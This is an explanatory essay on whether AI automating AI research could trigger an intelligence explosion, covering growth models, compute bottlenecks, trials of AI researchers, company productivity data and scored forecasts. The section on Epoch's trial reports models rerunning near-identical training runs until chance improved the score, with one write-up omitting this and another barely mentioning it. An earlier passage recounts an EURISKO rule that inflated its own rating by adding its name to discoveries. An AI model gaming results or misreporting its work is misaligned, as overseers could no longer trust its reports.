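The evidence for scale dependence comes from networks with at most 29 million parameters, and the 2023 figures are long extrapolations from them. Small errors in the measured trends would change the multipliers considerably, and more careful tuning might have helped the LSTMs. The study doesn't test better training data, and it ends before the reasoning models of 2024. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls the argument for a bottleneck suggestive and the evidence for it shaky. It also says that some earlier analyses erred in the opposite direction by underestimating software progress.

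### Doing more with the same chips

One reply is that researchers found algorithms suited to large training runs because their own runs were getting larger. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that if chips were scarce, people or AI systems would look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as university laboratories already do. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) finds that some innovations, such as layer normalisation, help even very small models, and suggests that more discoveries of this kind could keep AI improving when computing power is limited. But Gundlach and colleagues found that innovations of this kind have produced less than a tenfold gain in total. University researchers have had good reason to look for them for years, so the search would have to yield much more than it has so far.

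A second reply is that experiments can be small. If a test at a thousandth of the full size reliably predicts the full-size result, a laboratory can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu include this factor in their model and show that it has no effect on whether growth explodes if it stays constant, so AI researchers would have to keep getting better at predicting large results from small tests. The record so far is mixed. The Transformer beat the LSTM even in the comparison by Gundlach and colleagues that used the least computing power, so a small test would have identified the better design but understated its advantage. But in 2020 an influential study, based partly on models that were too small, recommended the wrong balance between network size and training data. By 2023, according to Gundlach and colleagues, following its advice would have wasted almost three-quarters of the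 computing power in a large training run.

AI researchers might also choose their experiments better, but the gain from this is limited. If one experiment in twenty is worth running, even perfect judgement would make the same chips only twenty times as productive.

The strongest reply to the objection is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If a discovery halves the computing power needed both to run an AI researcher and to carry out an experiment, the same chips can run twice as many of each. Neither input becomes scarce relative to the other, so σ no longer affects the condition for an explosion, which is again r > 1. However, running AI researchers and training experimental models are different jobs, and their efficiency may improve at different rates. When σ is below 1, the one that improves more slowly limits the rate of progress.

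This reply also fails if experiments have to keep pace with frontier models. The laboratory then uses each gain in efficiency to train a more capable model, its experiments have to grow to match, and it can run no more of them than before. It could avoid this by holding the capability of its models constant for a time and using less and less computing power to train them, while its AI workforce grew. Forethought considers workarounds of this kind plausible. Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as mixed, since nobody knows whether experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs.

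### Proposed experiments

Ho and Whitfill argue that researchers have got most of what they can from models and historical data, and should run experiments. They propose three:

- Give researchers randomly chosen budgets of computing power and compare how much they discover. If those with small budgets do nearly as well, a fixed stock of chips is less of an obstacle.
- Take algorithms that work in small training runs and test them in large ones. If they usually still work, small experiments can replace large ones.
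- Separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better training data. If data account for most of the progress, Ho and Whitfill would think an explosion less likely.

Cunningham and colleagues propose randomising labour as well as computing power, which would measure σ more directly. Companies choose their staff and chips together, for reasons that outsiders can't see, and random assignment removes that problem. Such a trial would be expensive, so they suggest using AI labour in place of human labour. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

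The survey would have trouble distinguishing the cases that matter. Under the formula above, with equal weights, doubling labour alone raises research effort by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could estimate the increase that precisely. With ten times the labour, the increases are 82% and 333%, which are much easier to tell apart. A laboratory could hardly hire ten times as many people for a trial, but it could run ten times as many AI agents. The result would then apply to that year's agents, since better ones might get more out of each experiment.

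No results from these experiments seem to have appeared by late 2026, apart from the scaling comparisons by Gundlach and colleagues, which are a small version of the second proposal. Whitfill and Wu said in 2025 that they planned randomised trials. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still listed surveys and field experiments inside leading laboratories as future work. Even simpler trials that vary only the amount of AI help are hard. METR (2026) notes that it is very difficult to measure accurately how much this help raises a researcher's productivity. Testing whether algorithms carry over to the largest models also requires a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

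### If AI pays for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Theorists hold that capacity fixed only to isolate the software loop.

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues drop this restriction in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), working paper 35155 of the US National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model has several research sectors, such as software and hardware, and two loops. In the technological loop, progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. In the economic loop, AI raises output, and the extra output pays for more research, including more chips. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

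Cunningham and colleagues build on this work to show how loops that are too weak separately can be strong enough together. In their version, the strengths of three channels have to add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop, and suppose that its strength is only 0.6. The second runs from capability to revenue to larger training runs. If 1% more capability brings in 0.5% more revenue, the company buys 0.5% more training chips and data, and these raise capability by 0.2%, this channel adds 0.2. The third runs from revenue to more computing power for research, both for experiments and for running AI researchers. If it adds 0.3, the total is 1.1 and growth accelerates. (These numbers are only an illustration, because nobody has good estimates of the second and third channels.)

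Davidson and colleagues run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, assuming that AI does all software research and 5% of research in other sectors. In the simulation, growth becomes infinite within six years. They find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough.

The economic loop weakens the objection, but if σ is below 1, research effort still can't outgrow the supply of chips for long. Expanding that supply takes time and depends on public consent. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

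## What has been observed of AI doing AI research?

Estimates of the return to research come from records of human researchers. Programmers have also run the feedback loop directly, first in small programs and more recently inside the companies that build the leading AI systems.

### Programs that rewrote themselves

In the late 1970s and early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built EURISKO at Stanford University, a program that explored a subject by applying rules of thumb. It stored those rules in the same format as everything else it reasoned about, so one rule could revise another. Lenat used it to design fleets for a space-war game and won the American championship with them in 1981. He won again in 1982, after the organisers changed the rules. Lenat weeded out the program's bad ideas as it ran, and gave himself about 60% of the credit.

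EURISKO's self-improvement didn't get far. One rule earned almost the highest possible rating by searching for valuable discoveries and adding its own name to the list of discoverers. In 1984, Lenat and John Seely Brown explained why AM, EURISKO's predecessor, had stopped making discoveries. AM made small changes to short programs in a language suited to mathematics, so many of the changes produced something meaningful, but fewer did as the programs grew longer. EURISKO could also revise its rules, but it still depended on Lenat for its knowledge of the world. Lenat then spent decades on Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand.

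Language models supplied much of that missing knowledge. Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer*, began with a short program that prompts a language model for better versions of some code and keeps the one that scores highest. They then had the program improve its own code, leaving the language model unchanged. With GPT-4, the program got better over several rounds and reinvented known search methods such as genetic algorithms. On a graph-cutting problem not used during the self-improvement, the improved version scored 74%, compared with 59% for the original. With the weaker GPT-3.5, the program got worse on average.

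*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang et al., 2025) applied the idea to a coding agent, which is a language model with tools for reading, editing and running code. Over 80 rounds, agents rewrote their own code and a system tested each new version on real programming problems. The share of problems solved rose from 20% to 50%. In a control run where the agent making the changes stayed the same, the share still reached about 39%. So recursion accounted for roughly 11 of the 30 percentage points, and ordinary repeated improvement for the rest. The underlying model stayed fixed here too, as did the procedure for choosing which agents to rewrite.

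### Trials of AI as a researcher

To improve the model as well as its tools, an AI system has to do the work of an AI company's research staff. Several trials in 2026 tested AI systems on parts of this work.

In a trial described in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method. The results were compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent human invention in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes, and which neither model had seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of AI chip time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat. On a generous assessment, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But its method slowed training, and at equal training time the figure was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique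 that did not improve performance.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's write-up mentioned this only in passing, and Sol's left it out. If people have to check every result for such tricks, their time still limits the pace of research, no matter how many AI researchers a company can run.

The training data of two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, probably included the human method. The models still failed to match its results, which suggests that carrying out a known idea was difficult for them, as well as coming up with a new one. However, Epoch chose a method that had worked well enough to publish, and most human researchers with the same budget might also have failed to match it. The comparison also covers only one method.

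In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power. The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors graded the results and rejected both. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* argues that the usual benchmarks can't detect this weakness because they contain only narrow tasks with checkable answers.

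*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) isolated one skill, the choice of experiments, and got a much more favourable result. On eight open-ended research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 designed experiments and drew conclusions while a fixed coding agent ran them. It used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If the result holds for large training experiments, a laboratory could learn more than twice as much from the same hardware, which would ease the shortage of chips.

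METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task that a system completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. These models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

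Performance seems to depend heavily on whether a computer can check the answer. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents ten faults of language models to reduce, such as deception and flattery. Benchmarks already existed for all ten, and each training run took about half an hour on one chip. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on office work that included graphic design and planning research projects. Much of this work is harder to check, and the best models earned 65% of the available marks. This pattern arises partly because developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which works best when a program can mark them.

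Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter to the rest of the economy. An explosion in algorithmic efficiency would require only the narrow ones to feed back into research. Many algorithmic improvements are easy to check, because a speedup in training can be measured directly. Agents might therefore make many such improvements quickly while still being unable to write a good paper. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that this kind of optimisation may soon reach diminishing returns, and that deeper changes to a model's design take more resources to test.

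No one yet knows how much of AI research falls on each side. Epoch AI has drafted a list of over sixty research tasks in six categories, and its researchers have used their own judgement to rate each task from 0 to 5 for how far current systems automate it.

### What the companies report

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. The share is also a poor guide to how much AI speeds up the work. If Claude had done its 26% instantly and people had taken as long as before on the other 74%, the work would have gone only about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if some of the work Claude led would not otherwise have been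 worth doing.

The share of OpenAI's research computing power that runs AI coding systems rose a hundredfold over six months. The share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%, but it could have risen from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.5% to 50%, which would have very different implications. It also measures how much computing power the company used for AI labour, not what the labour achieved. Still, companies rarely expand their use of something this much if they find it useless, which suggests that OpenAI found the systems useful.

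#### Lines of code

Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, works out what this might mean for research. Suppose that coding used to take half of a researcher's time and that AI does nothing for the other half. In a standard economic model, a researcher's output then rises by a factor of

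8^0.5 = 2.8

The result hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers who code faster will move their time to other tasks, so an eightfold rise in code means that AI has made each hour of coding far more than eight times as productive.

However, research needs computing power as well as researchers' labour. Kwa uses AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's suggestion that overall progress rises with labour to the power 0.55. On that assumption, a 2.8-fold gain in labour speeds up progress only 1.8-fold.

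These calculations assume that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. In an early METR trial, developers with AI wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task as they did without it, with an uncertain central estimate of 1.83. If Anthropic's code is 1.83 times as long as it needs to be, the eightfold rise becomes 4.4-fold, and a researcher's output about doubles. People also use AI to write programs they would not have bothered to write by hand, such as a tool for drawing diagrams of a project's tasks. Allowing for all this, Kwa estimates that coding agents increase a researcher's output about 2.5-fold, but notes that colleagues at METR disagree.

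Code volume has since risen much faster than any estimate of research progress. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) reports that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times its 2024 level. Kwa's simplest formulas would convert this into a 6.7-fold gain per researcher and a 2.8-fold overall speed-up. Measured progress at Anthropic has only about doubled in speed, so either many of those lines add little or their effects have yet to appear in finished models.

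#### What staff say

Self-reports have been less reliable. In METR's early 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, when it had made them about 20% slower. Models have improved greatly since then, but this doesn't make people better at estimating what they would have done without AI.

In March 2026, the median respondent to an Anthropic staff survey reported a fourfold gain in output. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. METR (2026) also reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the staff survey in that report provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

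Even accurate answers would not measure the pace of AI progress. Anthropic gave the fourfold figure in its April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview, but put the effect on overall progress "well short of" a doubling. It attributed the speed-up mainly to engineering rather than research judgement. Judgement also shows signs of improving. When Anthropic compared Claude's choices in AI research with those of its human researchers, it judged Mythos Preview's choices better 64% of the time, up from 50% for models from 2025.

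Company data can also make AI look less impressive than benchmarks do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths from inside OpenAI and Google with extrapolations of METR's time horizon. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Some gap is unsurprising because real work is messier than a benchmark task, but Naam finds the gap has been widening.

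### Nine per cent against fifteen

Cunningham and colleagues used figures of this kind to test whether the loop can already sustain its own acceleration. For this purpose, their three-part condition becomes:

return to research × gain in research effort per index point × index points per unit of efficiency > 1

They set the first number at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both appear to triple each year. They set the third at roughly 6.5, because multiplying training computing power by e (about 2.7) has added roughly that many points to the Epoch Capabilities Index. A doubling adds about 4.5 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as an equal increase in computing power. The remaining number must then exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

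A year in which efficiency triples adds about seven points to the index. If each point raises research effort by 15%, seven points roughly triple it, which matches what yearly growth in staff and chips has contributed. The loop could then keep up the pace without that growth, and a gain of more than 15% per point would make it accelerate.

For the actual gain, the authors compare Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with Anthropic's first coding agent. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more. Studies from early 2025 had not established that AI made engineers any faster, so the authors take the starting speed-up as none. They take the final speed-up as the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey:

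ln(4) ÷ 16 = 0.087, or about 9% per point

Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have taken a speed-up of nearly twelvefold.

The authors call the fourfold figure very likely too high, and use it to show that even a generous estimate falls short. The figure also comes from a survey about Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8. The conclusion still depends heavily on the return to research, and the table shows how high that return would have to be for different speed-ups.

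| Speed-up over 16 index points | Gain per point | Return to research needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4-fold (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 7.3 |
| 2-fold (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 3.6 |
| 4-fold (Anthropic's survey) | 9% | 1.8 |
| 12-fold | 16% | 1.0 |

Plausible estimates of the return for language models run from about 1 to 2.6. If the return is 2, 9% per point is already enough. But the fourfold gain applies to people's labour. Under Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, it raises total research effort only 2.1-fold, or 5% per point, which would be enough only if the return were above 3. A fixed supply of chips might also raise the threshold, because the algorithms that have helped most need large training runs.

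The 9% is also an average, but acceleration depends on how much the next point adds. Suppose the first eight points made engineers 1.25 times as productive and the last eight multiplied that by 3.2. The total would still be fourfold, but the later points would have added 14.5% each, almost enough to meet the threshold. The authors think the value of a point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

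They also suggest estimating the gain from spending instead of surveys. If a company spends efficiently, it spends more on inputs that contribute more, so the gain per index point equals the share of research spending used to run AI researchers, multiplied by a factor for how much one point improves each AI researcher. Older studies put this factor at 0.15 to 0.3. If a tenth of research spending went to AI researchers, each point would add only 1.5% to 3% to research effort. For each point to add 15%, at least half of research spending would have to go to AI researchers. Companies don't publish this share, so no one can complete the calculation.

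### The loop or more spending?

These estimates date from September. In November, METR published direct evidence that progress at Anthropic had sped up. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the nineteen months before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

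Anthropic's public risk report of August described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says METR calculated from the private version of the report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the models Anthropic had by mid-July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

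Faster progress does not by itself show that AI caused it. Epoch AI found that reasoning models had earlier made the trend roughly two to three times as steep on several measures, at a time when companies were also using more reinforcement learning and letting models compute for longer before answering.

Revenue growth is another possible sign of a strengthening feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, reports that the combined revenue of the frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it, which can happen even if no company's own growth speeds up.

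A single large model could also have lifted the index once without changing its trend. Anthropic credited human research for the identifiable advances behind Mythos Preview, its large step forward in the spring, but gave few details. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone fit a one-time jump at Mythos. The unreleased models in METR's data don't fit a jump alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before fits well. With so few models, this is hard to distinguish from a plain doubling of the slope.

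METR considered these explanations with far better data than anyone outside had. It was confident that the current acceleration was not caused by faster growth in the computing power used for training, and guessed that perhaps 80% of it was due to AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that if the pace has doubled and AI accounts for about 80% of the increase, AI alone has made progress roughly 1.7 to 1.8 times as fast. METR also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, although researchers saw "signs of life".

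Algorithmic progress may have sped up more than the index has. In Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, the index rises with both training computing power and algorithmic efficiency. If each used to supply about half of the index's growth, and growth in computing power has not sped up, then efficiency must be growing about three times as fast as before for the index to rise twice as fast. That would be a considerable change, because a software intelligence explosion depends on algorithmic efficiency.

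There are two reasons for caution about METR's attribution. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because of Anthropic's redactions, and the acceleration falls to 1.4-fold when models from all developers are included. The difference might be because Anthropic got more out of AI than its rivals, but METR also suggests that the company's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains.

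Even if the 80% is right, the effects of AI and spending partly overlap, because companies also pay for the AI's work. An AI workforce can grow because each system needs less computing power, because each system is more capable, or because the company gives the workforce more chips. Only the first two can continue in a software intelligence explosion. OpenAI's hundredfold rise shows that growth from adding chips can be very large. A company that moved a tenth of its chips from experiments to coding agents might speed up considerably, but it could do this only a few times before it ran out.

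Separating these effects requires knowing both how much AI researchers contributed and how much computing power they used. If progress kept accelerating after that computing power had stopped growing, the loop would be the likely cause. If the loop is the cause, the speed-up should also follow the internal release of each better model and be largest in the stages of development where staff use the model most. A company could test this directly by giving its newest model to some randomly chosen research teams a month before the others.

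Cunningham and colleagues list the figures that they would like companies to publish:

| Figure | What outsiders have now | What it would help to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024, at several scales | Uncertain estimates | Growth of algorithmic efficiency |
| Researchers and engineers, by seniority | Mostly total headcounts | Growth of human research effort |
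| Computing power for experiments, by field and year | A few estimates, mainly for single years | Whether a shortage of chips limits research |
| Computing power for running AI researchers | Almost nothing | Growth of AI labour, and its share of spending |
| Total research spending, with an index of input prices | Partial estimates | Growth of all research effort |
| AI's results on real training problems, and its share of technical advances | Benchmarks and company statements | AI's direct contribution |
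| Trials that measure the benefit of a more capable model | Mostly surveys | Gain in research effort per index point |
| Spending on training data | Very little | How much progress comes from data |

The first row matters most for the return to research, because the growth of efficiency is the biggest unknown in Tadepalli's model. Anthropic has said its redactions protect information that could help other developers, but many of the items are totals or growth rates, which would reveal much less than the design of an algorithm. OpenAI's hundredfold figure would have filled much of the fourth row if the company had also published the starting share.

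## Have the predictions of the rival views come true?

One way to test the theory is to measure its quantities, which would require figures that companies withhold. Another is to check what each side predicted. If Yudkowsky's ideas about optimisation were right, they should have helped him foresee developments that surprised his critics. The same goes for Hanson's reliance on economics.

This test is indirect. No intelligence explosion has happened, so nearly every prediction that can be scored is about the path to advanced AI: which methods would work, how much hardware they would need and how widely progress would spread. Someone could get all of that right and still be wrong about what happens once AI takes over AI research. A prediction matters here only to the extent that it follows from the same assumptions as the forecast of an explosion.

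### The 2008 debate, scored in 2023

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong, scored the debate using the 700-page collection of posts and later material from 2008 to 2013. ("FOOM" was Yudkowsky's word for a rapid explosion within a single AI.) The post covers only predictions that already had strong evidence for or against them, and compares how surprised a believer in each view would have been by that evidence. The last column of the table updates each item.

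| Yudkowsky's position | Verdict in 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyc, Lenat's hand-written store of common sense, is a dead end | Yudkowsky | Unchanged |
| AI will come before emulations of human brains | Yudkowsky, by a little | Stronger: AI writes most of Anthropic's code, and it is not an emulated brain |
| AIs will find it hard to exchange what they have learned | Hanson | Disputed |
| Improvements to one AI will do little for others | Hanson | Still Hanson, but companies now hide their methods |
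| Algorithms matter much more than computing power | Hanson | Both matter, and many algorithms need large training runs |
| The right design matters more than accumulated human knowledge | Unclear, perhaps Hanson | Still unclear |
| A few deep insights will be enough | Hanson, on one reading | More mixed than in 2023 |

The post concludes that Hanson did a little better, though a reader who weighted the topics differently could call it a draw or a clear win for Hanson. It also credits Hanson's rule of relying on concepts that have already led to successful predictions.

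Hanson's three clearest successes all concern whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest, so they count as closer to one success than to three. They weaken the forecast of a sudden, local takeoff, but they provide little evidence about whether progress accelerates when AI does the research.

The most important predictions concern computing power. Yudkowsky gave a "rough estimate" that a mind about as intelligent as a human could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps from 1996. Hanson thought that AI succeeded when hardware became cheap enough "to implement old methods more vigorously". That fairly describes AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition program that started the boom in deep learning, the training of large neural networks. AlexNet ran on graphics chips, which let its developers train a much larger network than before in a week. Over the next eight years, the computing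 power used in machine-learning runs doubled about every six months.

Algorithms have also mattered a great deal, but Gundlach and colleagues found that the most valuable ones need large training runs. This counts against Yudkowsky's scenario of an AI in a basement that thinks its way to superintelligence, because the AI would need a data centre to benefit from those algorithms.

The same study gives some support to Yudkowsky's belief that progress comes from a few deep insights, since it traced most of the efficiency gain it could explain to two changes. The 2023 post, by contrast, had relied on a remark by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that GPT-4 improved on GPT-3 through hundreds of small changes.

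### What the commenters disputed

The verdict on exchanging knowledge drew the most objections. Yudkowsky had argued in 2008 that AI designs were too varied for AIs to share knowledge, and that even two AIs with the same design would form thoughts "in a different language". Hanson expected designs to converge, as they do in most technologies, and they did converge on the Transformer. The post adds that people can connect a language model to an image model and merge two versions of an image generator by averaging their internal numbers.

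One commenter would have judged this item in Yudkowsky's favour, because two language models can't improve each other by exchanging internal representations, and developers usually train each new model from scratch. Another replied that averaging works for language models that share the early part of their training, but the first thought this requirement ruled out most pairs of models. Developers can also train one model on another's answers, which passes on much of its behaviour but not its internal workings. Whether Hanson was right depends on whether that counts as exchanging "cognitive content", and the debate never settled what the phrase meant.

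Hanson's case is stronger on sharing improvements, because a better Transformer helps with speech, images and text. But companies now keep many improvements secret, which can keep progress local. Yudkowsky expected progress to stay local, though he thought the cause would be incompatible designs.

Which view was right about human knowledge depends on which AI systems one counts. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games, and Yudkowsky took this as support for his view. Hanson called it very weak evidence, since he had always accepted that narrow tools could do this. Language models are much more general, and they learn from a large share of everything people have written. Developers now also train them by rewarding correct answers, which requires fewer human examples, but the models still start from human text.

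Another commenter judged Yudkowsky clearly ahead for expecting AI to arrive fairly soon and be general, and Hanson clearly ahead on computing power, huge investments and large projects that sell to the whole world. Yudkowsky has since claimed that he argued in 2008 that fairly simple designs would generalise widely. The post's author searched the collection for that argument and didn't find it. A later review of the post says that if people still dispute how a prediction turned out, it may have been no better than astrology.

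### The outcome that "shouldn't happen"

The 2023 post did not score the prediction closest to Yudkowsky's main claim. In that prediction, made in 2008, he ruled out an AI that programmers push somewhat past human level and that then keeps improving smoothly, without understanding its own workings and without an intelligence explosion.

Part of this has now happened. Public models match or beat skilled people at many coding tasks, their developers keep improving them, and no explosion has followed. But the models are not yet at human level across all of AI research, and the improvement may no longer be smooth after the recent speed-up at Anthropic.

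The prediction of an intelligence explosion has no deadline, so one that has not happened by 2026 might still happen in 2028. The prediction would be much less plausible if AI took over all of AI research and progress then continued for several years without accelerating.

### What had the theory predicted in advance?

In September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo challenged Yudkowsky on his record in an online conversation they later published. They began with recursive self-improvement. Ngo thought Yudkowsky had relied too heavily on one powerful abstraction and neglected how much progress would come before it applied.

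Yudkowsky said that deep learning had changed his mind a lot, because it had scaled and generalised faster and earlier than he had argued in 2008. He had concentrated on the most interesting way for AI to improve quickly and missed the duller one of adding far more hardware. He denied that this refuted his theory. He gave the example of a start-up that worries about serving a million users but fails because it can't hire programmers. Its ideas about serving a million users could still be correct. He said he had always meant self-improvement to explain how a sufficiently advanced AI would go much further, not how AI would reach human level.

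Ngo answered that the original argument had a hidden premise, that nothing else would make self-improvement much less relevant. He said the argument was wrong with that premise included. Yudkowsky agreed and said that people should state such premises explicitly.

His defence fits what he wrote in 2008, when he expected programmers to spend years bringing an AI to a critical point. But if the theory doesn't cover deep learning, deep learning's success can't support it either. That success still counts against Hanson's doubts about rapid progress.

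Many other people have underestimated AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores forecasts against 18 months of progress. Forecasters with excellent records on world politics were among those who underestimated it most, and AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. The leaders of AI companies were mostly the only ones who were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months. This fast progress isn't necessarily self-sustaining, though, because companies were also spending far more.

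#### Two data points

The conversation then turned to expected utility theory, which Yudkowsky used to predict how advanced AI would behave. In this theory, an agent weighs each outcome by how much it wants that outcome and how likely it thinks the outcome is. Ngo asked what the theory had successfully predicted in advance, because a theory with such strong implications for things nobody can check yet should also reveal something new about things people can check.

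Yudkowsky replied that the theory's deep predictions are usually also common sense, such as that people want some things more than others. He compared it with evolutionary psychology, which predicts that people enjoy sex. Everybody already knew that, but it is still evidence, because without evolution organisms would have no reason to enjoy reproducing more than rolling down hills. He said there are "only two major datapoints" for general optimisation processes, natural selection and humans, and that people can either work out what each theory implies about them or claim to be too humble to do so and rely on some unstated theory instead.

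Ngo objected that people easily overestimate how well an elegant theory fits facts they already know, and that advance predictions are nearly the only reliable protection against this. He thought that having so few cases made the theory's lack of new predictions about them even more serious.

Yudkowsky is right that an observation supports a theory if the theory makes it more probable than rival theories do, whether the observation came before or after the theory. He also complained, fairly, that Ngo was applying the demand for advance predictions selectively. An essay by Christiano arguing for a gradual takeoff had made no detailed advance predictions either, and much of it explained why its view need not match the pace of human evolution.

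Ngo is right about the practice. A straight line can pass through any two points, so a perfect fit to two points is no evidence that the relationship is linear. Known cases can test a theory only if the theory was precise enough that it could have failed to fit them. Yudkowsky's 2008 theory was not that precise, because he had not worked out what it implied about the pace of growth in either of his two cases.

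Yudkowsky also made some short-range guesses in the conversation. He said he expected AI to kill everyone before self-driving cars were commercialised, and two months later softened this to something he would "very tentatively guess". Companies now sell driverless taxi rides. He said he would not be surprised by AI companions with humanlike conversation, and these now exist. He also did not expect AI to move GDP off its trend before the end of the world. So far it hasn't visibly done so, but anyone who expects businesses to adopt AI slowly would have predicted the same.

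### The Olympiad bet

Yudkowsky and Christiano tried to find a prediction they disagreed on that could soon be checked. They chose the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six very hard problems. *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, posted in early 2022, records their odds. Christiano gave an 8% chance that an AI would reach the gold-medal standard at a contest from 2022 to 2025, and a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem. Yudkowsky gave at least 16% for gold, which Christiano later treated as exactly 16%.

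In July 2025, two AI systems reached the gold-medal standard. *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's announcement that an experimental language model had worked under the contestants' rules, with two sessions of four and a half hours and no tools or internet. Willison reported Google's result two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (2025). Both systems scored 35 points out of 42, solving the first five problems and failing the sixth. Christiano confirmed that Yudkowsky had won. Christiano's more confident prediction held that year, because neither system solved the sixth problem, which was the hardest under the rule he had set in advance.

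Christiano had proposed scoring the bet by the probability each side had given to the result. Yudkowsky's 16% was twice Christiano's 8%, so he gained one bit when an AI won gold. That would double his weight relative to Christiano's, and someone who had trusted them equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained a factor of 92/84, or about an eighth of a bit.

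The bet's result may be worth less than one bit of evidence. Christiano stopped recommending the doubling to others because neither he nor Yudkowsky had thought about the question carefully, and a commenter suggested a factor of 1.05 instead. Yudkowsky, like Christiano, had thought that gold was unlikely. Another commenter on the bet had given it a 30% chance based on "just an intuition", and by the same scoring beat Yudkowsky by 0.9 bits, nearly as much as Yudkowsky beat Christiano.

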